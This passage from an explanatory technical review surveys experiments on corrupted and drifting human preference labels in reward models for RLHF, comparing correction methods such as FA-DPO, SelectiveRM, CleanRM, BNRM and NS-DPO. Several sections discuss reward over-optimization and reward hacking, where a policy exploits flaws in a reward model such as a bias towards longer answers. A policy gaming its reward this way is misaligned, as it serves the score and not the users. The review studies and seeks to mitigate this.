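To test whether the damage affects the answers users see, Wu had a small language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model then selected the answer it scored highest from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to all 64. Wu graded the selected answers with the reward model trained on the original labels. Selecting with that model raised the grade by 0.335. The gain shrank as Wu swapped more labels, and at 50% selection was no better than picking at random.

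The grader was a reward model rather than a person. It had learned from the same imperfect human labels, favoured longer answers, and agreed with people's rankings on only about two thirds of test pairs. The clean model's gain is also inflated because Wu scored its choices with the same model or a near copy. The test shows how much swapping labels changes a reward model, which is not quite the same as how much worse its choices become for users.

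The highest score from every corrupted model, even the one trained on pure noise, rose as the number of candidates grew. Wu calls this an illusion of optimization. It happens because best-of-n selection takes the maximum score, which tends to rise with more candidates even when the scores are random. The highest of 64 random numbers from a normal distribution is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. A rising reward score during best-of-n selection is therefore not evidence that the answers are improving.

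Wu did not go on to train a language model with reinforcement learning, where errors could do more harm. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) that a 10% increase in flipped labels can cut the trained model's win rate by 30%. A developer who saw pairwise accuracy drop by 0.9 points would expect a far smaller effect.

### Do other experiments disagree?

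In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a much gentler decline in performance under random labels. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2, a data set of about 8,700 training comparisons in which labellers rated the strength of their preference on a seven-level scale. Their reward model learns cut-off points on the score difference that separate, say, "slightly better" from "better". They replaced some or all of the labels with random ones, made five passes through the data and tested the models on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. Average accuracy fell from 84.3% with the original labels to 80.4% with a quarter of them replaced, 75.7% with half, 72.2% with three quarters and 53.2% with all of them.

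Replacing a label with a random one is milder than swapping it, because the random label is right half the time. Replacing a share c of the labels multiplies the majority's margin by 1 − c, the same effect as swapping c/2 of them. The table puts both experiments on this scale. Because the two tests differ in difficulty, it shows how much of the clean model's lead over random guessing was lost.

| Equivalent share of labels swapped | Experiment | Lead over guessing lost |
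|---|---|---|
| 10% | Wu, small model | 5% |
| 12.5% | Afsharrad and colleagues | 11% |
| 20% | Wu, small model | 14% |
| 25% | Afsharrad and colleagues | 25% |
| 30% | Wu, small model | 26% |
| 37.5% | Afsharrad and colleagues | 35% |

The results agree closely, considering how much the models and data sets differ. Wu's more alarming conclusion comes from the margin and the best-of-n test, neither of which Afsharrad and colleagues report for their noisy models. "Graceful" fairly describes the accuracy figures in both papers, but those figures don't show how well the scores would hold up under optimization.

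Afsharrad and colleagues tested a second kind of noise by moving labels one level up or down the scale. Even when they moved every label, accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 81 and 85%. They say the learned cut-off points absorbed the error. A simpler explanation is that moving one level can turn "slightly better" into a tie but cannot reverse a preference. Developers can conclude from this experiment that they needn't worry much about labellers who misjudge how strongly they prefer an answer, but they can learn little from it about labellers who choose the wrong answer.

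### How repeated passes lead to memorization

Both experiments used few passes over the data, which probably protected the models. Suppose everyone agrees on the better answer in each of a group of similar pairs, but 10% of the labels are wrong. The model first learns whatever feature the better answers share, and the margin between the two answers' scores grows. At a margin of 2.20, the gradient from each correct label has shrunk to 0.1, while the gradient from each wrong label has grown to 0.9. The gradients from nine correct labels then cancel the gradient from one wrong label, so the model stops changing the weight it gives the shared feature.

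The training loss can still fall, but only if the network uses details unique to each pair, such as an unusual phrase, to give the wrongly labelled pairs their own scores. This doesn't lower the loss during the first pass, because each pair appears only once. On later passes the pairs repeat, so memorising them does lower it. The network ends up reproducing the wrong labels, and any new answer that contains the unusual phrase gets a distorted score.

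Xu and colleagues describe this order, with general patterns learned first and individual errors later, as a consistent finding about deep networks. It is also the reason for training reward models for only one pass. An early alternative called iterative data smoothing allows more passes, but after each one it moves every label part of the way towards the model's prediction, so a label that repeatedly conflicts with the model's predictions gradually loses influence. This method depends on the model being right before smoothing starts, and it would strengthen any bias the labellers shared.

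How many training passes are too many depends on the model and the data. After five passes over HelpSteer2 with its original labels, Afsharrad and colleagues' model predicted the exact preference level for 60% of training pairs but only 30% of test pairs, so much of what it learned didn't carry over. When all the labels were random, however, its fit to the training data barely improved, so five passes were not enough for this 8-billion-parameter model to memorize about 8,700 arbitrary labels.

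### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

The simplest remedy is a corrected loss like the one in robust DPO, which assumes the same flip rate for every pair. Xu and colleagues drop that assumption in a method called flipping-aware DPO, or FA-DPO. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, and ε the estimated chance that someone flipped it. The loss is

−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)].

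The expression in brackets is the probability of the recorded label after a possible flip, so the model learns to predict the noisy labels while its scores represent the clean ones. This changes which labels have the most influence. The table shows the size of the gradient from a single label at different current reward margins, with ε = 0.1.

| Loss | Margin +2 | Margin 0 | Margin −2 | Margin −5 |
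|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Label smoothing | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Robust DPO | 0.24 | 0.63 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| FA-DPO | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.05 |

Under the first three losses, a label has more influence when the model assigns it a lower probability. FA-DPO gives very improbable labels almost no weight, on the assumption that they were probably flipped. This should make memorization much slower, but if the model is confidently wrong, the labels that could correct it will also have little influence.

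FA-DPO estimates the flip probability ε for each pair using logistic regression on the length of the answers, their predictability under the language model, and the scores the model currently gives them. For each feature, the regression uses the average over the two answers and the absolute difference between them. A warm-up phase first fits the flip estimates using what the language model has learned early in training, before it can memorize errors. The method then alternates between updating the flip estimates and updating the language model. If ε rises above 0.5 for a pair, the gradient changes direction, which in effect reverses the label.

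Xu and colleagues prove that the trained policy matches one learned from clean labels as long as the flip estimates are accurate, but this condition is hard to meet. As the previous section showed, a 74% majority is compatible with several combinations of flip rate and true preference, and adding features doesn't determine which is right. Because the flip estimate depends partly on the model's own scores, the method could also treat labels as flipped simply because they conflict with those scores. And if people make more mistakes on long answers because they favour length, the method might learn that labels on long answers are noisy without learning the direction of the errors.

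An earlier method, R3M by Bukharin and colleagues (2024), also fits the noise and the rewards together. According to Xu and colleagues, it assumes that the noise is sparse, meaning that most labels are correct and a few are badly wrong. The standard way to express this in statistics is to give each pair its own adjustment δ and charge a price λ for using it:

loss = −log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|.

For most pairs the best δ is zero. When a label conflicts so strongly with the model's rewards that the gradient would exceed λ, adjusting δ becomes a better way to lower the loss than changing the rewards, and the label's influence stops growing at λ. This limits the damage from a badly wrong label without anyone having to know the flip rate in advance. The assumption suits a few careless labellers better than a whole group who misunderstood the instructions.

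### Leaving out suspicious labels

Developers can try to find and drop the wrong labels instead of correcting the loss, as RIME (Cheng et al., 2024) does. Networks learn general patterns before individual errors, so labels with a low loss early in training are probably correct, and those with a high loss may be wrong.

In preference data, though, a label with a high loss often records a real minority preference rather than an error. Suppose a model correctly scores response A 2 points above response B for a kind of pair, so that 88% of people prefer A. If 10% of labels are then flipped, just under 20% of the recorded labels favour B, and more than half of those come from people who do prefer B. Dropping every label that favours B therefore removes more real preferences than errors, and leaves a data set in which everyone seems to prefer A.

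Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, look at similar answers as well as the loss. Optimal transport is a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to match one set of items to another. Their method, SelectiveRM, works as follows:

1. A pretrained network turns every answer into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that similar answers are close together.
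2. The reward model predicts a score for every answer.
3. The method calculates a cost for matching each recorded label with each prediction. The cost is low if the two answers are similar and the label agrees with the prediction.
4. It finds the cheapest matching that uses only a share κ of the labels, and leaves out the rest.
5. The reward model trains on the matches, and the cycle repeats.

If 20% of the labels are wrong, κ should be about 0.8. Pan and colleagues use separate software, Cleanlab, to estimate the share of wrong labels.

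Pan and colleagues tested the method on three data sets with 20% of the training labels flipped. The mean squared error on clean test labels fell from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Other methods achieved much of this improvement, and the best of them reached 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. When the researchers used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its safety score on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

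The method assumes that correct labels agree with the labels of similar answers more than wrong ones do. This is reasonable for scattered mistakes, but Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when the errors follow a consistent pattern. Such patterns can arise without an adversary. If most labellers reward padding in answers to medical questions, for example, their labels will agree with one another, and SelectiveRM will discard the labels of the few who noticed the padding. It would also be a risky way to clean data that spans a change in preferences, since the first labels after the change look like outliers.

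### Using a small set of trusted labels

A set of labels known to be right can break the tie between noise and real preference. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, set aside 5% of the training data as a clean set and corrupted the rest. A small network then estimates two flip rates for every answer, μ for good answers marked as bad and ν for bad answers marked as good. Given a recorded label r of 0 or 1, the estimated true label is

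(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

The network adjusts μ and ν until the corrected labels match the clean ones on similar answers, again by optimal transport. A reward model then trains on a corrected loss. For an answer recorded as good, it is

[(1 − ν) × loss if good − μ × loss if bad] / (1 − μ − ν).

If both flip rates equal e for every answer, this is the robust DPO correction. CleanRM adds a way to estimate different rates for different answers.

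The table gives the mean squared error on clean test labels, including for an ablation of CleanRM that used one flip rate for all answers. TrainRef is the strongest of the competing methods that also had access to the clean set.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.107 | 0.122 | 0.086 |
| CleanRM, one flip rate | 0.081 | 0.114 | 0.077 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.065 | 0.107 | 0.057 |
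| TrainRef | 0.064 | 0.105 | 0.057 |
| CleanRM | 0.059 | 0.102 | 0.049 |

On all three data sets, estimating separate rates helped more than applying a single correction. On UltraFeedback with 20% of the labels flipped, CleanRM still explained over 47% of the variance in the test labels when given a fifth of the clean set, compared with 48% in the main test. It also had a larger effect on a trained language model than SelectiveRM did, raising the HarmBench safety score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.665 to 0.794.

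Gains are likely to be smaller in practice for several reasons. First, neither CleanRM nor SelectiveRM has been tried on preference pairs. Both experiments turned ratings of single answers into "good" or "bad" labels, and Pan and colleagues leave pairs to future work. The difference matters because when one class is much smaller than the other, a method can gain a lot just by recovering the true proportions. The reported scores imply that only about a tenth of HelpSteer's test answers belonged to the smaller class. If the training data had the same balance, flipping 20% of the labels in each class would mean that about two thirds of the answers labelled as the smaller class didn't belong to it. Preference pairs have no such proportion to recover, because the order of the two answers is arbitrary.

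The uncorrected models also had more opportunity to memorize errors than an ordinary reward model, because they trained for up to 600 passes over the data, although training stopped early if validation results stopped improving. A developer who trains for a single pass already avoids some of the damage that these methods repair.

The artificial noise may have suited CleanRM in particular. The researchers trained a reward model on clean labels and used its predictions to set the probability of flipping each answer's label, so flip rates varied smoothly with features that a similar network could detect. Real mistakes also depend on who was labelling and how tired they were, which can't be seen in the text of an answer.

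CleanRM also needs someone to decide which labels are clean. An expert can settle whether an answer contains an error, but on a question of taste the expert's label is one more opinion, and the method would treat labels that disagree with it as noise. The clean set also needs to be recent, because one collected before the guidelines changed would lead CleanRM to "correct" newer labels back to the old standard.

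### Limiting what the reward model can learn

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, leave the labels as they are and restrict the reward model. An ordinary reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of thousands of features, any of which can raise or lower it. That gives it plenty of room to pick up on length or stock phrases. In their Bayesian non-negative reward model, or BNRM, the score is

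r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K,

where θ measures how strongly each of K factors is present in the answer, and Φ how much each factor is worth across all answers. None of these numbers can be negative. A prior distribution favours values near zero, so that only a few factors should matter for any one answer and only a few should matter overall. The differences between scores then go into the usual Bradley-Terry formula.

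BNRM also treats θ and Φ as uncertain. For each answer, the language model outputs a probability distribution over θ instead of a single value, and training maximizes

average log-probability of the labels − η × (distance of θ and Φ from their priors),

where the distance is a KL divergence and η sets its weight. A factor has to improve the predictions by enough to justify moving away from the prior. A quirk that explains one wrong label usually won't, which is why this should discourage memorization. Duan and colleagues report that BNRM reduces over-optimization and copes better with unfamiliar data than the methods they compared it with.

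BNRM doesn't need a flip rate or clean labels, but it assumes that misleading features are weak or inconsistent enough for the prior to remove them. That assumption is reasonable for scattered errors. But if labellers favour longer answers across most of the data, length is one of the strongest and most consistent factors, and a model limited to a few factors is likely to keep it.

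## Experiments that change preferences partway through the data

Random label swaps spread errors evenly through a data set, but when preferences change, the outdated labels all come from before the change. A developer who knows the dates can therefore give them less weight. Son and colleagues tested this idea with non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), a version of DPO that uses the weighted loss described earlier. In each test, they spread the preference pairs over 100 periods, changed the labelling rule along the way, and measured pairwise accuracy on labels that followed the final rule.

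| Data | Preferences before and after | Timing of the change | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Two lists of eight feature weights | Gradual, middle third | 2,000 |
| Survey questions | US opinions, then German, Japanese or Brazilian ones | Gradual, middle third | 10,000 |
| UltraFeedback | PairRM's choices, then ArmoRM's | Abrupt, at period 51, 66 or 81 | 10,000 |
| Anthropic's harmlessness prompts | ArmoRM's helpfulness score, then its safety score | Abrupt or gradual | 15,000 |

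Two existing reward models, PairRM and ArmoRM, stood in for human labellers. All the experiments except the synthetic test fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B.

### Gradual change

On the synthetic data, ordinary DPO did worst. NS-DPO and a sliding window, which trains only on the most recent periods, ended up about equally accurate. The best window was 33 periods, almost exactly the time since the drift had ended. A window of 50 did worse because it included data from roughly the second half of the drift. A window of 10 eventually did about as well as the best one but took longer to train because it used so few pairs. NS-DPO's main advantage in this test was that it worked with a wide range of settings. A developer who knew when the drift had ended could have got the same accuracy by deleting the older data.

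For the survey test, Son and colleagues turned each country's answers into preference pairs. If 40% of a country's respondents chose answer A and 20% chose B, a label from that country favoured A with probability two thirds. The first 33 periods used US opinions, the last 33 used the other country's, and the periods in between shifted steadily from one to the other. Averaged over all 100 periods, the labels reflect a roughly equal mix of the two countries' opinions, so ordinary DPO learns a compromise. With γ = 0.95, the last 33 periods receive about 82% of the weight.

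NS-DPO scored above 60% on new questions, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. The gap may look small partly because of how the test was built. If the researchers drew the test labels at random in the same way, an answer that two thirds of Germans prefer would lose a third of its comparisons, and even a perfect model would score well below 100%. They also kept pairs whose probabilities differed between the countries by at least 0.2, which includes pairs where the majority fell from 90% to 70%, and most of the old labels for those pairs are still correct.

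The gap was larger, at over 10 points, when the labels moved gradually from helpfulness to safety. Labels followed the helpfulness score for the first third of the periods and the safety score for the last third, with the weight shifting from one to the other in between. (The formula printed in the paper has the two weights the other way round, which looks like a misprint.)

### Why late changes do the most damage

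In the tests where preferences changed abruptly, the gap between NS-DPO and the ordinary methods was larger when the change came later, reaching as much as 20 points. The table uses results from the UltraFeedback test to show why.

| Change at period | Share of labels from before the change | Their share of the weight at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 7% |
| 66 | 65% | 16% |
| 81 | 80% | 35% |

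Son and colleagues also varied how often PairRM and ArmoRM disagreed, from half of the training pairs to all of them. When the two models disagree on every pair and the switch comes at period 81, 80% of the training labels contradict the test preferences. This is worse than swapping half of the labels at random, which leaves no information, because most of the information in these labels describes the old preferences. By the (1 − 2e)² rule from earlier, 10,000 labels with 80% reversed are as informative as 3,600 consistent ones, so an ordinary model can learn the wrong ranking quite reliably.

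A late change also leaves fewer labels that reflect the new preferences. After a switch at period 81, only about 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs do, so even a method that ignored all the earlier pairs would have little to train on.

NS-DPO stayed above 50% accuracy throughout, but its scores may be less reliable than that accuracy suggests. If all the labels reverse at period 81, the new labels have 65% of the weight and the old ones 35%. The best-fitting score difference for a repeated pair then ranks the answers correctly but is only log(0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.6, even though every current label favours the same answer.

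When the two reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, NS-DPO and ordinary DPO performed about equally well.

### Data without drift, and dates in the prompt

Developers often don't know whether preferences have changed, so it matters whether discounting older data hurts performance when preferences are stable. Son and colleagues tested this by training on UltraFeedback labels from ArmoRM alone, and NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO. At γ = 0.95 the effective sample size is about 39 of the 100 periods, so the discounting was equivalent to dropping some 6,000 of the 10,000 pairs, without a visible loss. That is encouraging, though it probably reflects how little another 6,000 pairs add to the first 4,000 on this data set. If the data covered many rare topics with only a few pairs each, discounting the older ones could hurt performance much more.

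Another approach is to add the period number to each prompt and train as usual. In principle, the network could then learn the old and new preferences separately and apply whichever fits the period. In the survey test, this did not meaningfully improve on ordinary DPO. One likely reason is that the network has to learn that the number affects which answer is better, but it can learn most of what the labels have in common without using the number. The test also used period 101, which never appeared in training. More data or a more capable model might change the result.

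### How much these tests can show

For the abrupt change from helpfulness to safety, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the known date of the change:

γ = 1 − log(100) / (100 − change period).

For a change at period 81, this gives a γ of about 0.76, and all the labels from before the change together hold less than 1% of the weight. Setting γ this way uses the date of the change to effectively discard the earlier labels. A fairer comparison would have used the same date to train ordinary DPO only on the later data, but the researchers tried sliding windows only in the synthetic test. The UltraFeedback results are stronger evidence because γ stayed at 0.95 regardless of when the change occurred.

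All the drift was simulated, and in the abrupt tests one automated labeller replaced another all at once, whereas human preferences may change on some topics and stay the same on others. The experiments also scored fixed pairs of answers, so they don't show whether people would prefer what the trained models write. Every language-model test used DPO, so the experiments didn't test the weighted loss on a separate reward model. Llama-2-7B was released in 2023, and a stronger model might make better use of dates or of small differences between old and new prompts. No independent team appears to have replicated the results.

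There is some evidence of the same problem with real people. In a study of kidney allocation, Keswani and colleagues trained models on individual participants' answers and tracked the error rate on their later answers. For participants with unstable preferences, the models got worse over time in three of four settings. Those models predicted choices between short patient profiles, so the finding supports the worry about drift but gives little indication of how large the effect would be for a language model.

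### Training on one batch after another

A developer can train on the old labels first and then on the new ones, instead of weighting a pooled data set. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one objective and then another. They measured the share of pairs on which the gap in favour of the preferred answer was wider than in the original model, so 50% means no change. The last column below comes from runs with the two objectives in reverse order.

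| First objective, then second | First objective, before and after stage two | Second objective after stage two | Second objective if trained first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, helpful (HH-RLHF) | 67.0% → 61.4% | 57.8% | 66.1% |
| Helpful, harmless (HH-RLHF) | 66.1% → 55.4% | 59.7% | 67.0% |
| Verbose, coherent (HelpSteer2) | 86.1% → 80.1% | 59.8% | 66.0% |
| Coherent, verbose (HelpSteer2) | 66.0% → 57.0% | 83.9% | 86.1% |
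| Harmless, helpful (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 95.6% → 95.9% | 58.7% | 67.3% |

The second stage usually weakened the first objective without erasing it. In PKU-SafeRLHF, where the harmlessness labels gave a much stronger training signal, it did not weaken the first objective at all. The last two columns, which matter more for drift, show that the model learned each objective less well, by between 2 and 9 points, when it had trained on another one first. Part of the reason may be that the second stage of DPO uses the model from the first stage as its reference, and so penalizes moving away from it. If the first batch contains outdated preferences, training on a second batch may not fully remove their effect.

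These objectives are only a rough stand-in for preference drift. The helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF share fewer than 1% of their prompts, and Bhandari and colleagues found no pairs with reversed labels. The model could therefore, in principle, fit both sets of labels, which would be impossible under a true reversal.

How much a reward model should retain from earlier training depends on whether its old labels are still correct. *HPSv3++* (2026) deals with a case where they are, extending a reward model for generated images to pictures from newer generators. It uses orthogonal gradient descent, which removes from each training step the part that would alter what the model learned from the old data. This suits input shift, but under preference drift it would also preserve outdated preferences. Orthogonal gradients may also not be enough to prevent forgetting. Bhandari and colleagues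 found that a model still forgot even though its second-stage gradients were already almost orthogonal to those of the first objective. They checked only the small set of added weights they were training, so they treat this result as suggestive.

The same forgetting also occurs in robotics. *FLoRA* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on new preferences damages a robot's existing reward function, and it limits the damage by confining the update to a small low-rank adjustment. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a language model kept earlier preferences as it learned new ones from simulated users, but the old and new preferences were compatible.

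*PEARL* (2026) tests a case where only some preferences flip, and the learner should forget those and keep the rest. At a flip rate of 0.5, a model that stopped learning earned an average reward of 0.541, no better than random choice at 0.542. After ten passes through the users' interactions, a simple method that kept learning reached 0.601, and *PEARL*'s own method reached 0.641. After a single pass, all of them were between 0.541 and 0.547. Adapting to the new preferences therefore took many passes over the same data, and earlier sections showed that such repetition can make a model memorize wrong labels.

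Some methods avoid putting old and new judgements into one set of weights. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) stores each user's preferences in an explicit memory, where the system can replace an outdated entry such as a favourite drink. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) has people rate an agent continuously while it acts, and turns their ratings into preference pairs only within windows of ten ratings, or about five seconds. It ignores differences smaller than 5% of the rating range. Because the method never compares an early rating with a late one, it is protected against a rater who becomes stricter over the session. But pairs from different windows will still contradict each other if the rater changes their mind about which behaviour is better.

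*Bring Your Own Knowledge* (2025), a survey of ways to update language models, calls continual preference alignment "a relatively underexplored area". Few of the experiments since then reverse preferences in a language model's training data and then compare ways of handling the old labels.

### When the policy leaves the training data behind

Reinforcement learning shifts the reward model's inputs even if people's preferences never change. The reward model trains on answers from the starting model, but the policy's answers become increasingly different from those as it learns. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out that more labels on the starting model's answers may not fix this. A reward model that can't match human judgement everywhere has to be less accurate on some answers, and ordinary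 training makes it most accurate on the starting model's.

Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the same labels, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. For answers A and B, the weight is

w = [π(A) / π₀(A)] × [π(B) / π₀(B)],

where π is the current policy's probability of writing the answer and π₀ is the starting model's. The probability that a person prefers A to B doesn't appear, because it is assumed to be the same before and after and so cancels out. The correction therefore handles input shift and does nothing about preference drift.

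Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on summarizing Reddit posts and on short chatbot requests. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, rather than people, labeled 278,496 training pairs and judged the results. They trained the policy on 100,000 samples at a time and retrained its reward model between stages. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

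| Task and policy | Standard reinforcement learning | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries are large, and they held up when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, with the score rising from 57.0% to 70.4%. It is less clear that the weights produced them. At each new stage, the method also resets the reference for the KL penalty to the latest policy, which lets the policy move further from its original starting point. In a single-seed ablation, standard training scored 59.6% and the full method scored 71.7%. Resetting the KL reference alone, without retraining the reward model, raised the score to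 67.5%, about two thirds of the full improvement.

The weighting was also very weak. If each of 100 tokens in a pair of answers becomes 10% more likely, the pair becomes almost 14,000 times more likely, so a few pairs could easily dominate training. To prevent this, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns even a millionfold ratio into a factor of about 1.014. The correction could therefore matter only for pairs the new policy would almost never produce. Their ablation doesn't include a reward model retrained without weights, so the remaining four points could come from the weights, from retraining itself or from chance.

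Reweighting also can't add judgements missing from the old labels. If the policy starts giving a new kind of misleading answer, no old pair shows that people dislike it. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also aims to adapt the reward model to the policy's current answers during reinforcement learning. It reports faster training and better results on an evaluation set, but it too relies on the original preference labels.

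### Collecting new labels in rounds

The more expensive solution is to have people label the new policy's answers, train a new reward model on them, and repeat. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi simulated four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), in most cases with eight random seeds. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy answered 1,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the answers in place of people, and a 70-million-parameter reward model trained on those labels. They compared three ways of using the data from successive rounds: keeping only the latest batch, pooling all the batches, and sampling equally from each batch so that the total stayed the size of one.

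After a single round, quality collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, all three approaches avoided this collapse. Pooling gave the best results, while the equal sample did only slightly better than the latest batch alone. Since the pooled reward model had up to four times as many labels, most of its advantage probably came from having more data. Improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained.

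Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most reliable choice. When the policy instead continued from the previous round, it could not recover after over-optimizing in round two, and its average score from the large reward model stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. A better reward model may therefore not be enough to correct a policy that has already learned to exploit a worse one.

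In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues describe the ideal end point as a reward model that wouldn't change if the developer optimized a policy against it, collected new labels and retrained. They explain that the usual proof that repeated retraining reaches such a model doesn't apply here, because a small change in the reward model can lead to a very different policy.

Wolf and colleagues' results favour keeping every old label, while Son and colleagues' favour discounting them, because the two teams held different things fixed. In the four-round experiment, the large reward model's preferences never changed, so every old label remained correct and useful. In the NS-DPO experiments, the preferences changed but the source of the answers stayed the same. When a developer collects a new batch from a new model under revised instructions, both the preferences and the source of the answers change,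 and neither team's results show how quickly to discount the old labels in that case.

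## Studies of real labellers and preference datasets

The experiments described so far used known errors or known changes in preference. With real labels, nobody knows which ones are wrong, so researchers infer the error rate from how often labellers agree, how well a classifier predicts the labels, or how a trained reward model handles them. These methods can give very different estimates for the same data set. Some of this work also shows how labels change when new labellers join a project, which is easy to mistake for a change in individual labellers' preferences.

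### What agreement rates imply

Wu reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators of HH-RLHF on 63% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Random guessing would give 50% agreement.

To convert agreement into an error rate, suppose that every pair has a correct label and that two raters each miss it with probability e, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

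a = (1 − e)² + e² = ½ + ½(1 − 2e)².

Rearranging gives (1 − 2e)² = 2a − 1. At 63% agreement, the right-hand side is 0.26, so e is 24.5%, close to the "more than 25%" that Im and Li cite for the same data set. Earlier sections used the factor (1 − 2e)² to convert a number of noisy labels into an equivalent number of clean ones. By that rule, HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs carry about as much information as 42,000 pairs with no errors.

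| Comparison | Agreement | Error rate, if equal | Clean labels per recorded label |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT labellers with one another | 73% | 16% | 0.46 |
| Anthropic researchers with HH-RLHF annotators | 63% | 24.5% | 0.26 |
| Participants in Wu's study with HH-RLHF labels | 56.1% | 32.5% | 0.12 |

Equal error rates are a convenient assumption. If Anthropic's researchers never made a mistake, the annotators would have to be wrong 37% of the time to produce the same 63% agreement. The last row compares labels from 50 people recruited online with someone else's existing labels. If the existing labels are wrong 24.5% of the time, the recruits' error rate would be 38%.

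The formula also can't separate mistakes from honest disagreement. Even if nobody makes mistakes, two random people agree 63% of the time when people split 75.5% to 24.5% on every pair. The rate is the same if everyone agrees on 26% of the pairs and people split evenly on the rest. Wu cites research that found diverging preferences in over 30% of examples and traced them to systematic causes, so at least some of the disagreement is probably honest.

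These possibilities set different ceilings on a reward model's accuracy. When each test pair has only one label, even a model that always picks the response most labellers prefer will contradict some labels. The ceiling is 63%, the same as the agreement rate, if labellers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 75.5% if they split in the same proportion on every pair. Wu's small model, trained on the original labels, ranked about two thirds of test pairs correctly, so it may have had less room for improvement than that score suggests.

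High agreement doesn't prove accuracy either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory book, lists preferences for longer answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common errors in preference data. If all the labellers share such a bias, the formula will give an error rate of zero. Screening can have a similar effect, because a developer that hires only labellers who agree with its researchers will get higher agreement whether or not the researchers are right.

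### An estimate that 39% of labels are wrong

Pan and colleagues, who developed SelectiveRM, used Cleanlab to estimate noise in five public data sets. This software flags labels that conflict with a classifier's confident predictions.

| Data set | What people or models judged | Share of labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm, and preferences | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Ratings of single answers | 3.6% |
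| UltraFeedback | Ratings of single answers | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Which of two answers is better | 39.0% |
| SHP | Which of two Reddit comments is better | 47.8% |

The two data sets with very high estimates are the ones that record only the winner of each pair. Pan and colleagues' method scores one answer at a time, and they count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice its number of training pairs. They therefore seem to have split each pair into one answer labelled good and one labelled bad. Such labels are hard to predict even when they are right, because a good answer can lose to a better one that is not part of the classifier's input.

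Suppose that every label is correct and that the two answers in each pair are drawn at random from the same pool. An answer at the 70th percentile of quality then wins 70% of its comparisons. A classifier that judged each answer without seeing the other would guess the wrong label 25% of the time, even if it knew the answer's exact percentile.

Cleanlab's basic rule is more cautious. It flags an answer labelled "bad" only if the classifier's predicted chance of "good" is at least as high as its average for answers labelled "good", and it treats answers labelled "good" the same way. In this example the average is two thirds, and the rule flags 11% of the labels, all of them correct. With a weaker classifier, whose predictions are well calibrated but cluster around 50% with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, the same rule flags 39% of labels even when none are wrong.

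The estimate also fits poorly with the agreement rate. If 39% of HH-RLHF's labels were wrong, a researcher who never made a mistake would agree with them only 61% of the time, slightly less than the 63% reported. A developer who put 39% into a noise-corrected loss would probably correct far too much. Some of HH-RLHF's labels are surely wrong, but the 39% estimate reflects how hard it is to recognize the winner of a comparison from one answer more than how often people choose badly.

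A classifier can learn errors that follow a pattern, so a low share of flagged labels is only weak evidence that a dataset is clean. Wu recounts that a software bug distorted the scores in UltraFeedback. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug by inspecting the data manually, months after the dataset's release.

### Labellers who defend the wrong choice

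Wu tested whether developers can catch errors by asking labellers to explain their choices. The test adapted an experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with another. In the original experiment, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters then handed them the other one. The participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often gave confident reasons for choices they had not made.

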